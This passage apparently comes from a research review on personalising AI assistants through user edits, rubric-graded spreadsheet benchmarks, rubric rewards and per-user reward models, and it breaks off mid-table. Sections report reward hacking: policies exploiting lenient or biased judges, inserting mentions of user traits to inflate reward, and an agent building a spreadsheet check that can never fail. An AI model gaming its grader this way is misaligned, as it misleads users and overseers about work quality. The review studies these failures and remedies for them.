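The experiments used the two tasks from PRELUDE, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the drafts and Qwen 3 32B simulating the user. A thorough editor corrected each draft to fit every preference that applied, while a partial editor corrected it to fit only some of them, picked at random each time. A thorough editor corrected the 200 test drafts, whichever editor had supplied the training data. The table gives the average edit cost per word of draft, which can exceed 1 if the final version is longer than the draft.

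| Method | Emails, thorough editor in training | Emails, partial editor in training | Summaries, thorough editor in training | Summaries, partial editor in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Early ensembling | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Late ensembling | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

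The summary results fit the theory's prediction about imitation well. Supervised fine-tuning nearly halved the edit cost when it learned from a thorough editor but barely reduced it with a partial one. DPO also did better than supervised fine-tuning on both tasks when the editor was partial. The theory doesn't obviously explain why DPO did worse than no training on the summaries from a thorough editor. A training fault may have contributed, because DPO often produced models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before scoring.

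Combining the methods clearly helped with summaries. For emails, DPO alone did as well as or better than either combination. Misra and colleagues favour late ensembling because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method, but that shortfall was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for early ensembling, and the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. They did not run the cost-based method because it was too hard to implement, so only two of the three uses have experimental support here.

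The email training set held 10,000 examples. A person who corrected ten drafts every working day would need about four years to produce that many, so a developer would have to pool many people's edits, which brings back the problem of training for an average user. Late ensembling might help by using one person's first few dozen edits to choose among policies trained on other people's edits.

### People with real emails to write

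The users in the preceding experiments were language models. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead tested *PersonaMail*, a writing assistant, with 16 people aged 23 to 32, mostly students and early-career professionals, who wrote difficult emails such as turning down a request from a friend. The user first sets factors such as how well they know the recipient, and can save these settings for later emails. When the user edits a draft, the assistant shows the question "Why did you make this change?" and stores the old text, the new text and the reason. One participant's stored instruction was "don't be so sappy". Later the user can select a passage and press Quick Fix, which suggests a revision based on similar past edits.

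Everyone wrote one email with an ordinary chatbot and Gmail, then three related emails with PersonaMail.

| | Chatbot and Gmail | PersonaMail, first email | PersonaMail, later emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and settings | 6 min 2 s | 10 min 21 s | 4 min 18 s |
| Revising | 9 min 22 s | 7 min 30 s | 4 min 37 s |
| Total | 15 min 24 s | 17 min 51 s | 8 min 55 s |

The first email took about two and a half minutes longer than with the chatbot, and each later one took about six and a half minutes less. Quick Fix accounted for 34% of the revisions in the later emails, and participants accepted 89% of its suggestions. They accepted 94% of the suggestions from another feature, which offers different approaches to a passage, such as a vaguer or fuller excuse. Quick Fix works only on passages the user has chosen to change, so a high acceptance rate is easier to reach than with unprompted suggestions.

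Yao and colleagues had people use the chatbot first so that PersonaMail's questions wouldn't improve their chatbot prompts. That order is reasonable for comparing first emails, but nobody wrote a second or third email with the chatbot. Some of the time saved on later emails could come from practice or from writing the same sort of email again, and the saved settings probably account for a good part of the rest. The study shows that people will use suggestions based on their own corrections, but not how much time those suggestions save.

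Corrections can also change what an assistant does. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for organising seminars that turns users' edits into email templates, rules for following up, and conditions under which it must stop and ask. Ten people tried it over two days in a simulation and grew more comfortable handing tasks over, though they still wanted control over unusual cases.

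### Why a light edit is hard to interpret

Users often leave a draft alone because it is good enough. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao et al., 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, and wrote others unaided. A model that measures writing style placed the edited texts closer to AI writing than to the person's own. Yet participants felt the edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they wrote alone. They may not have noticed the remaining AI phrasing, or may not have cared about it. Either way, a policy trained on the edited texts would learn some of the AI's style as if it were the user's.

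CIPHER is vulnerable to the same problem because it treats a nearly unchanged draft as confirmation of the preference it had inferred. Its simulated user approved a draft only after checking it against the true preferences. If a real user accepted a mediocre draft with few or no edits, CIPHER would store the wrong description of their preferences and use it again.

Edits also mix the user's preferences with facts the assistant doesn't have. The user who changed Thursday to Friday may have just heard on a call that the client was away, and an assistant without access to that call can learn nothing useful from the change. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical encounters. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain added information that the model's inputs don't support. They then trained small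 models on partly synthetic edits to hospital summaries. In 8 of 10 cases, nurse practitioners found the original model's summary more faithful to the patient's records than the trained model's. When they removed the unsupported edits before training, the trained model did at least as well as the original in 9 of 10 cases.

Jeong and colleagues also tried removing personal edits, such as a preference for bullet points, because they wanted a model that suits all clinicians. A filter for emails would have to keep those edits, because the assistant needs to learn from them. Personal edits are also difficult to tell from general ones. In the clinicians' case, automatic labels matched the experts' labels on only 13 of 25 edits.

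Written rules may make it easier to separate a user's taste from the facts in their emails, since a rule such as "skip the greeting" contains no facts. *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues, 2024) compared AI drafts with texts people had written, including Enron emails, and trained a small model to predict style rules that would make the drafts more like those texts. In 92% of comparisons, human judges preferred the output of a large model following these rules to that of a small model fine-tuned on the texts themselves, partly because the fine-tuned model invented crucial information. The difference in model size probably accounts for some of that margin.

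None of these studies directly tests how haste affects users' corrections. Baumler and colleagues required at least two minutes of editing, which rules out the quickest approvals. Misra and colleagues' partial editor comes closest, but it chooses at random which preferences to enforce, so each one eventually appears in the data. Someone answering email between meetings is more likely to fix the same obvious faults every time and never correct the subtle ones. Collecting more of these edits would not reveal the preferences behind the subtle faults.

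An assistant could also reduce the number of words the user edits by writing bland emails. Suppose the user would want a ten-word personal remark with probability $p$. If the assistant includes the remark, the user deletes $10(1-p)$ words on average, and if it leaves the remark out, the user types $10p$ words on average. The assistant therefore minimises edits by including the remark only if $p$ is above one half. If the user deletes every unwanted remark but adds a missing one only half the time, leaving it out leads to only $5p$ typed words on average, and the threshold rises to two thirds. The assistant would then leave out a remark that the user had a 60% chance of wanting.

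No study here tests whether training on edit cost has this effect. Tests with the simulated users would probably miss it, because those users correct any draft that lacks the right style, even an inoffensive one. Baumler and colleagues find that people's texts are more alike when they start from AI drafts, even after editing. This similarity comes from the drafts, not from training on edits, but it suggests that many people would accept a bland email.

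## Financial spreadsheets: turning quality into written criteria

A correction shows what one person disliked about one draft, and the assistant has to guess the rule behind it. In some professions, people have already written down many of the rules. In finance, for example, bankers and accountants pass workbooks to colleagues who have to check and reuse them, so the industry has published codes of good practice and firms add their own guidelines. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) turned such rules into a test called MBABench-2.0 in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*.

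The test has 101 tasks, ranging from company valuations to loan schedules and personal-finance calculators. For each, an agent receives a workbook containing instructions, assumptions and questions, and has to build the calculations from scratch. The longest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The rubric has 129 criteria. Fixed rules check 20 of them, including whether the answers are right. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for inspecting workbooks, checks the other 109, such as whether the row labels are clear. All tasks share 93 of the criteria, and each task's author decides in advance which of the other 36 are relevant.

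### House standards

The published codes leave some conventions open. For example, a workbook can show costs as negative or positive numbers, as long as it uses the same convention throughout. But a colleague who is used to one convention may misread the other, so the right choice depends on who will use the workbook.

Poeltl and colleagues settle such questions in advance by giving every agent a short file of "house standards", written like a firm's internal guidelines. It sets the sign of costs, the number formats and where to put the log of changes. The judge then only has to decide whether the workbook follows these standards. The agents see the house standards but not the rubric or its weights.

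This also keeps matters of taste separate from arithmetic. If the correct answer is a cost of 500 and the agent enters −500, the answer still counts as correct, and a separate criterion covers the sign convention.

However, all the agents work to the same house standards, so the test measures how well they follow one imaginary firm's rules, but not whether they would switch conventions for another firm that wanted the opposite. A test of switching would be easy to add by changing a line in the file and the matching line in the rubric.

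### One criterion and its weight

One criterion, "Single date driver", requires one clearly labelled date that determines every time period in the workbook. Suppose a company's planned sale of a subsidiary slips from 30 June to 30 September. An analyst changes one cell if the workbook meets the criterion, but if the agent typed the dates in separately, the analyst has to find and change each one, and may miss some. Until the sale slips, both workbooks give the same valuation, so a program that compares only the numbers could not tell them apart.

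Each criterion is either met or violated, and its share of the total score is

$$w_i = \frac{b_i d_i}{\sum_{j \in A_c} b_j d_j}\, W_c$$

Here $b_i$ is a base weight for the criterion's importance, $A_c$ is the set of applicable criteria in the same category, and $W_c$ is the category's fixed share of the score. The factor $d_i$ is 0.35 for nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping what was already in the workbook, and 1 for the rest. For example, "Single date driver" has a base weight of 5 and belongs to a category worth 7% of the score. The discounted weights in that category add up to 11.9, so the criterion is worth 5/11.9 × 7% ≈ 2.9% of the score, compared with 10.4% for getting all the answers right.

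Finance experts chose these constants by judgement, and the total score is hard to interpret. An agent that returned the original workbook unchanged would generally score about 50%. The main measure is therefore the pass rate. To pass, a workbook must have every answer right and stay within a limit on violations at each level of importance:

| Importance | Number of criteria | Base weight | Violations allowed |
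|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Highly important | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| Important | 52 | 2 | 3 |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 1 | 2 |

### Checking the judge

The limits are above zero partly because the judge makes mistakes. To measure how often, Poeltl and colleagues made two versions of a correct workbook for each of the 109 judged criteria, one that clearly met the criterion and one that deliberately violated it. The judge graded each version three times and was right in 98.2% of the 654 verdicts.

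Real attempts were harder to judge. Experts graded 12 of them, and the judge agreed with the experts on 96.4% of 1,152 decisions. It wrongly reported a violation for 1.8% of the criteria that the workbooks met, and missed 11.1% of the real violations. At that false violation rate, a perfect workbook would collect about two false violations across the 109 criteria. It would still pass about 95% of the time, because the limits allow several violations. The published pass rates are probably too high, because the judge misses some real violations and the limits allow several more.

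A more expensive judge, Claude Fable 5.1, found more violations but ranked the three agents it regraded in the same order. All of this evidence suggests that the original judge applied the criteria accurately. It doesn't show whether the criteria match what the recipient of a particular workbook cares about, which the experts decided when they wrote the rubric.

### Why most workbooks failed

The best of more than 20 agents, GPT-6 Astra working in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks, and many of the weaker agents passed none. The same model could do much better or worse depending on the product it ran in. Newer models have since appeared. Poeltl and colleagues give no pass rate for people because it would depend on their experience and the time they had. The 16% therefore does not show how far agents lag behind human modellers.

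Wrong answers account for many of the failures. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the best agent got every answer right only 59% of the time. Among all attempts with wrong answers, 44% failed because the agent misread the instructions, for example by paying a full monthly salary twice a month. Another 28% failed because the agent lacked professional judgement, for example by paying off debt from cash while a committed credit line sat unused. Technical faults, such as blank answer cells, caused 15%, and errors in building the calculations caused 11%. In the remaining 2%, the agent accepted an implausible result.

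Workbooks with the right answers often failed too. One task requires a daily forecast of a company's accounts over ten years and includes 130 questions about it. Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Cowork, answered them all correctly. Its workbook still failed because it violated two ultra-important criteria, and the rule allows only one violation. Its dates and ten-year horizon were fixed, and it broke when key inputs changed substantially.

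Some workbooks contained checks that could never fail. In one, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. A judge that looked only for whether a check existed would have accepted it.

### Matching a reference file instead

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) mostly avoids judges. Experts built complete workbooks from real company data, then removed parts or inserted errors, and the agent has to restore the missing parts or correct the errors. For 297 of the 321 tasks, a program compares the agent's cells with those of the original workbook. The other 24 tasks, which involve charts, use a rubric because a good chart can take many forms.

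The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 35% overall. On the financial modelling tasks, it got 90% of the relevant cells right, but its whole workbook matched the original in only 34% of tasks. These figures can't be compared directly with the 16% on MBABench-2.0 because the models and tasks differ.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* grades workbooks by matching cells, which works only if each task has exactly one solution. Two experts who had not written a task therefore solved it independently, and the team revised it until their solutions agreed. This is sensible for testing accuracy, but it removes tasks for which two competent people would build different workbooks, so the benchmark doesn't test the part of the work that depends on the user. Cell matching could also pass a workbook with typed-in dates if its values matched, and fail a correct one with a different layout.

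### From a checklist to a reward

A rubric that can grade a finished workbook can also supply a reward for training. Rubrics come from educational testing, and Chen and colleagues call them atomic if every criterion is a single yes-or-no question. Such questions are easy to turn into a number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medical and scientific questions. For each question $x$, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually with a reference answer to work from. A model judge then decided whether the policy's answer $\hat y$ met each criterion, with $c_j = 1$ for yes and 0 for no, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

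$$r(x,\hat y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, common errors that the answer should avoid, had a weight of 0.9.

Suppose a spreadsheet rubric has one criterion of each kind: the valuation is correct (essential), one date drives the timeline (important), there is a table of contents (optional), and no formula contains typed-in numbers (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. A workbook that meets only the first two criteria earns 1.7/2.9 ≈ 0.59. A workbook with a wrong valuation that meets the other three criteria earns 1.9/2.9 ≈ 0.66. If these were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would reinforce the workbook with the wrong valuation.

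Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge use the whole rubric to give one overall rating from 1 to 10, without fixed weights. The judge can then count a wrong valuation more heavily than a table of contents. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, although it is harder to see why an answer got its rating.

The main comparison was with a judge that gave a rating from 1 to 10 without any rubric. Training with the rubric-guided rating led to scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations shows where the improvement came from:

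| What the judge had when rating answers in training | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and the two together helped most. So a good part of the benefit came from information about what a good answer contains, not from the checklist format. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using one generic list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", but it did worse than rubrics written for each question. That result is discouraging for training a personal assistant on a list of general criteria. A user's corrected drafts might serve as reference answers, but this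 experiment had no individual users.

A weakness of the main HealthBench result is that the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers in both training and testing. A policy that learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would have scored well in both. The multiple-choice result is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on picking the right option.

### How policies game the judge

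Later work shows that the worry about GPT-4o-mini was justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. At regular intervals, they asked three frontier models whether the answers really met the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

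The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, which were about equally common. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a loosely related point in place of the exact one. The "single date driver" criterion would be prone to the first mistake, because a judge can easily see that a date has a label but has to trace many formulas to confirm that the date drives every period.

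A better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare a policy's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the models preferred the trained policy on 86% of the medical questions, but without it they preferred the untrained one on 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. An email rubric that rewarded thanks, reasons and alternative dates, but never brevity, would probably have a similar effect.

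Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased a judge by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. In six of eight training runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to learn sooner if the feature was already common in good answers. Ordinary training raised one model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

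This suggests that harmless habits are the riskiest for a personal assistant. If a judge slightly favours emails that open warmly, and good emails often do, a policy could soon open every email that way, even for users who never do.

### Making the reward harder to game

Some remedies change how the reward is calculated. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks at questions about images and uses fixed checks for as many criteria as possible. If a criterion concerns a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. In a test with answers designed to fool the system, this method gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when the extracting model could see the correct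 values and 21.2% when a judge replaced the fixed checks.

Yu and colleagues also set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion. In the earlier example, the workbook with the wrong valuation would then get no reward, however many optional extras it had. The same rule would suit an assistant that must never reveal a confidential attachment, since politeness should not make up for a leak.

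Another approach is to keep changing what the policy is rewarded for. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, but scored every attempt at a question on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable. They tracked real quality with a stronger judge that was not used in training. On science questions, this judge's score for the policy trained on all the criteria peaked at 67.5% and later fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria left out, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points.

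Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. The peaks were also close together, so stopping the ordinary training at the right moment would have achieved nearly as much. It is hard to know when to stop because the training judge's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They let the policy write answers with the rubric, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In their experiments, this likelihood stopped improving at about the same time as the real quality.

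*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the criteria one at a time, adding a new one every 100 steps and giving the newest criterion half of the total weight. The judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each on its own. On short stories, the trained model beat the original in 74% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. People also preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. That human check makes the result more convincing than most in this area, though fiction is quite different from spreadsheets or email. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

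A stronger judge can also be an unreliable measure of success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, describes an experiment in which policies trained with a reasoning model as the judge learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. It also cites a test of 18 judges on difficult, disputed criteria. Their accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

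### Revising the grader along with the worker

The remedies so far keep the judge itself fixed. Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, revise it during the process instead. DUET has a solver, which does the task, and a grader, which evaluates the result. Both are language models whose weights never change. What changes is their written instructions, which mostly start out empty. Each round has four steps:

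1. DUET picks a batch of tasks, favouring those whose grades have changed most in recent rounds but sometimes returning to others.
2. The solver attempts them.
3. The grader inspects the results, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and writes a critique with evidence.
4. Another model, the update agent, makes a small revision to one set of instructions. It revises the grader's in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered ones.

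Changing the solver's and grader's instructions one at a time makes it easier to tell which revision helped. If both changed and the scores rose, the work might have improved or the grader might have become more lenient.

The team tested DUET on 400 tasks from the original SpreadsheetBench, where the edited cells must match a reference workbook, and on 60 tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments that come with an expert's finished work. The score on GDPval is how often a grading model rated the solver's work above the expert's. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the solver and the grader.

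| Method | SpreadsheetBench, tasks correct | GDPval, win rate against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| No added instructions | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| SkillOpt, with a fixed grader | 81.6% | 48.8% |
| GEPA, with a fixed grader | 82.8% | 50.7% |
| DUET | 84.7% | 52.2% |
| DUET's solver updates, with the benchmark's own grader | 84.7% | 54.9% |

SkillOpt and GEPA are existing methods that revise only the solver's instructions. On SpreadsheetBench, GEPA improved the score by 10 points and DUET by 12, so most of the gain there did not require changing the grader. On GDPval, DUET's lead over GEPA is smaller than the variation between runs.

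The graders improved unevenly. The GDPval grader scored the better of two pieces of work higher 68% of the time before the revisions and 79% after. On SpreadsheetBench, the figure rose only from 72% to 73%. A solver that keeps improving gives the grader new kinds of mistakes to learn from. The clearest support for revising both comes from a third test, of long answers to financial questions, where the grader improved from 68% to 75% when the solver was changing too, but only to 69% when the solver stayed the same.

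DUET uses a separate validation set with known correct results to decide when to stop and which versions of the solver and grader to keep, but it never uses correct answers to revise the instructions. The validation set protects against a grader that starts rewarding the wrong things, because its errors would show up there. Gao, Pal and colleagues report that running a fixed number of rounds without the validation set worked about as well, so its labels may not be essential in these tasks. They still needed labelled test tasks to find that out, and they had no people judge the results.

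For personal work, where the grader's criteria come from matters more. The update agent searches the web for current good practice and avoids rules that fit only one task. This is a reasonable way to learn what most professionals expect of a workbook, but it would not reveal that a particular manager hates colour coding unless somebody supplied evidence.

### Mentioning the user to please the judge

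Telling the judge about the user creates another way to game it. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions for people with written profiles. They first used a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, and the policy learned to add a short note after its answer that named some of the user's traits. This raised the reward considerably but barely improved the answer. An assistant asked for a budget template would be doing the same if it added a note saying that the layout suits the user's diet, hobbies and home town.

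A reward model can easily give high scores to answers that mention a user's traits without using them, because personalised answers do tend to reflect the profile. Such mentions only look like personalisation, much as the spreadsheet check that can never fail only looks like a check. In an email, they could also do harm by revealing to the recipient things the user would have kept private.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the reward model with one that writes a critique before scoring the answer. It rates the answer from −5 to +5 for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness, and the reward is a weighted sum of the three. The personalisation rating is supposed to penalise answers that merely list facts or include ones irrelevant to the question. The naturalness rating penalises stilted or wordy writing, so a policy that forces in personal details should lose points there too.

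The policy also uses the critique to rewrite its answer. The reward model scores the new version, and training uses all the original answers and some of the rewritten ones. Suppose the critique of the budget answer is "drop the remark about cycling and add a column for irregular income, since the user is freelance". The policy can then learn from an answer that uses the profile properly, which it might rarely have produced without the critique.

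This raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, against GPT-4o to 64%, from about 53% with standard reinforcement learning. The comparison corrects for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. Three human experts agreed fairly well with the main judge, GPT-4.1. But the users were only profiles, and other language models supplied the preferences and critiques used to build the reward model. So although the method reduces one obvious kind of false personalisation, the results don't show that a real person with the same profile would have preferred its answers.

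### Someone still has to write the criteria

Criteria work well for standards that many people share or that somebody has already stated. A model judge can apply 109 of them to a workbook with few errors, and training can use the same judgements if the developer guards against gaming. But the preparation takes a lot of work, about 2,095 hours for MBABench-2.0. A firm can justify some of that effort because hundreds of employees will follow the same guidelines. It is harder to justify for one person's household budget or inbox, where only that person benefits.

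Most people also have no house standards to provide, because they have never put many of their preferences into words. A language model could draft criteria from their old workbooks, but not everything in a workbook is a deliberate choice, and lightly edited emails have the same drawback.

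## A separate reward for each user

People who can't write down their preferences can usually say which of two drafts they like better, and developers already collect many such comparisons to fit reward models. The usual reward model pools everyone's choices, so in the 70/30 example it scored declining the meeting higher for all 100 users. Pooling has less obvious effects in cases that example left out, where there are more than two options and some users care more than others.

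### What a pooled reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the day of the week or a momentary slip. For a personal assistant, the most important hidden context is who made the choice. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. For an option $a$ among $n$ options, it is

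$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$, with one half for $a$ against itself. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores. Real reward models satisfy these conditions only roughly.

Suppose an assistant summarises the morning's email for 100 users and can include or leave out reminders from clinics and pharmacies. The reminders slightly annoy 80 users, lowering their satisfaction by 1 point each. The other 20 rely on them to take their medicine and gain 20 points each. Including the reminders therefore raises satisfaction by an average of 3.2 points per user. But users choose to leave them out 80% of the time, so that option has a Borda count of 0.65 against 0.35, and a policy trained on the pooled reward would drop the reminders for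 everyone. The result would be the same if the 20 users gained 2,000 points each. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college-admissions chatbot stops mentioning a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off.

The strength of a preference disappears because a comparison records which option won but not by how much. They show that the Borda count can also be written as

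$$BC(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[F_{z}(u(a,z))\big]$$

where $u(a,z)$ is how much user $z$ values option $a$, and $F_z$ converts this into the share of options that the user values no more than $a$. Nobody can push an option higher than the top of their own list, however much depends on it. This isn't always a fault, since giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. But more data wouldn't change it. They also prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone if it doesn't know who made them.

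The Borda count also differs from majority rule. Suppose 55 of 100 users would rather decline a clashing meeting than move it, and would rather move it than accept it. The other 45 like moving it best and declining it least. Declining beats each alternative 55 to 45, yet its Borda count is 0.53, while moving has 0.65 because nobody ranks it last. Moving seems a reasonable compromise, but it wins only because accepting is also an option in the data. Users can also manipulate the result. If the 55 users falsely claimed to prefer accepting over moving, the count for moving would fall to 0.47 and declining would win.

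To detect such disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each output a range of possible scores. They tried this on a dataset in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When one model was trained on either set of judgements alone, the content of the answers explained at least 77% of the variation in its scores, but when it was trained on both, the content explained only 53%. A developer could use a similar measure to find out that users disagree about clinic reminders, but the assistant would still need another way to learn which users want them.

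### A few shared directions and a short list of weights

Fitting a separate reward model to each user would solve that problem, but hardly anyone will make the thousands of comparisons it takes. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, share most of the work among users. Their reward model gives each output several scores instead of one, and each user has a short list of weights that combines them:

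$$r_i(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{R}(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y), \qquad w_{ib}\ge 0,\quad \sum_b w_{ib}=1$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the output, $R_1,\dots,R_B$ are the shared reward directions, and $w_{ib}$ is how much user $i$ cares about direction $b$. The method is called low-rank because, in a table of every user's scores for every output, each user's row would be a weighted sum of the same $B$ patterns. Recommender systems have long used the same idea to predict which films someone will like.

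Training finds the directions and the weights together. It minimises

$$\sum_i \operatorname{mean}_{k}\, \log\Big(1+e^{\,r_i(x_k,\,y_k^-)\,-\,r_i(x_k,\,y_k^+)}\Big)$$

where $k$ runs over user $i$'s comparisons, $y_k^+$ is the chosen output and $y_k^-$ the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry method with a personal score, and taking each user's mean keeps people who made many comparisons from dominating. When a new user arrives, the directions stay fixed and only the weights need fitting.

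This can be done by hand when there are only two directions. In this example they are called brevity and warmth, although the directions that LoRe learns have no names. A new user gives brevity a weight of $w$ and warmth a weight of $1-w$, and chooses between two email drafts three times. For each choice, the table shows the chosen draft's score minus the rejected draft's score in each direction.

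| Choice | Lead in brevity | Lead in warmth | Lead in the user's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −6 | $10w-6$ |
| 2 | −2 | +8 | $8-10w$ |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | $2$ |

The third choice doesn't help estimate the weights, because the chosen draft was better in both respects and would win for any $w$. The first choice suggests a high $w$ and the second a lower one. The chosen drafts' leads in these two choices always add up to 2, so the pair of choices is most probable when the leads are equal, at $w = 0.7$. Each lead is then 1, and the model gives each choice a probability of 73% and the pair 53%. With equal weights for brevity and warmth, the pair's probability would be only 26%.

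The assistant can now score drafts for this user. A draft rated 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth scores 2.4, and a draft rated 1 for brevity and 4 for warmth scores 1.9. The model's predicted probability that the user will pick the shorter draft is 62%.

Bose and colleagues built their directions on top of an existing reward model, which they left unchanged. They measured how often LoRe correctly predicted the choices of people who weren't in the training data.

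| Dataset | New users | Comparisons per new user | One reward model for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The first result is the least informative because each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a randomly weighted mix of ten existing reward models' scores, which is exactly the structure that LoRe assumes. The other two datasets contain real people's choices. On Reddit summaries, the gain was small when each training user supplied 150 comparisons, but 6 points when each supplied 100. The gain of 10 points on PRISM, whose participants came from 75 countries, is impressive for about four comparisons per person, but LoRe was still wrong about 29% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

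A follow-up, *One Adapts to Any* (2026), also learns the best starting point for a new user's weights, so that a few small adjustments are enough. But both methods can only mix directions they learned from earlier users. If none of those users minded exclamation marks, there may be no direction that captures a new user's hatred of them, however many comparisons the new user makes.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better assistant?

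Bose and colleagues tested how well LoRe predicts people's choices between existing outputs. They did not train an assistant on LoRe's scores, and they point out that the people in old datasets can't be asked about new outputs.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests both steps. It uses 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each with criteria for what the person asking wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them, and reward models had to score the first higher. The highest accuracy in any of the three subjects was 76%, achieved by Gemini 3 Flash. When it could see the true criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time, so the hard part is working out what the person wants.

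Even the 76% doesn't measure personalisation, because the models in the main comparison didn't see the user's history. They could do better than chance because some personal criteria, such as advice on talking to a supervisor, are things most people would want. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general. People rated them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, and rated the chosen ones 4.9 to 5.0. Reward models designed for personalisation did no better than ordinary ones, partly because they had been trained on other data and had to be adapted, since each user in the benchmark asks only one question.

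Ma, Gao and colleagues then used six ordinary reward models to improve a very small language model. In one experiment, the language model wrote 16 answers and a reward model picked the best. In the other, they trained the language model on the reward with PPO, the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO was derived. A model judge scored how well the final answers met the personal criteria. Without a reward model, the average score was 0.136.

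| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Score, best of 16 answers | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
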